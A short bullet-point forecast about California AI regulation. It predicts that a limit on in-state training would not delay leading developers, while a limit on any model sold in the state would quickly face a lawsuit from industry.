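- If California limits only training that takes place inside the state, no leading developer will postpone a model because of it, since the largest training sites are elsewhere. If the limit covers any model sold in California, a company or trade group will sue before it takes effect.
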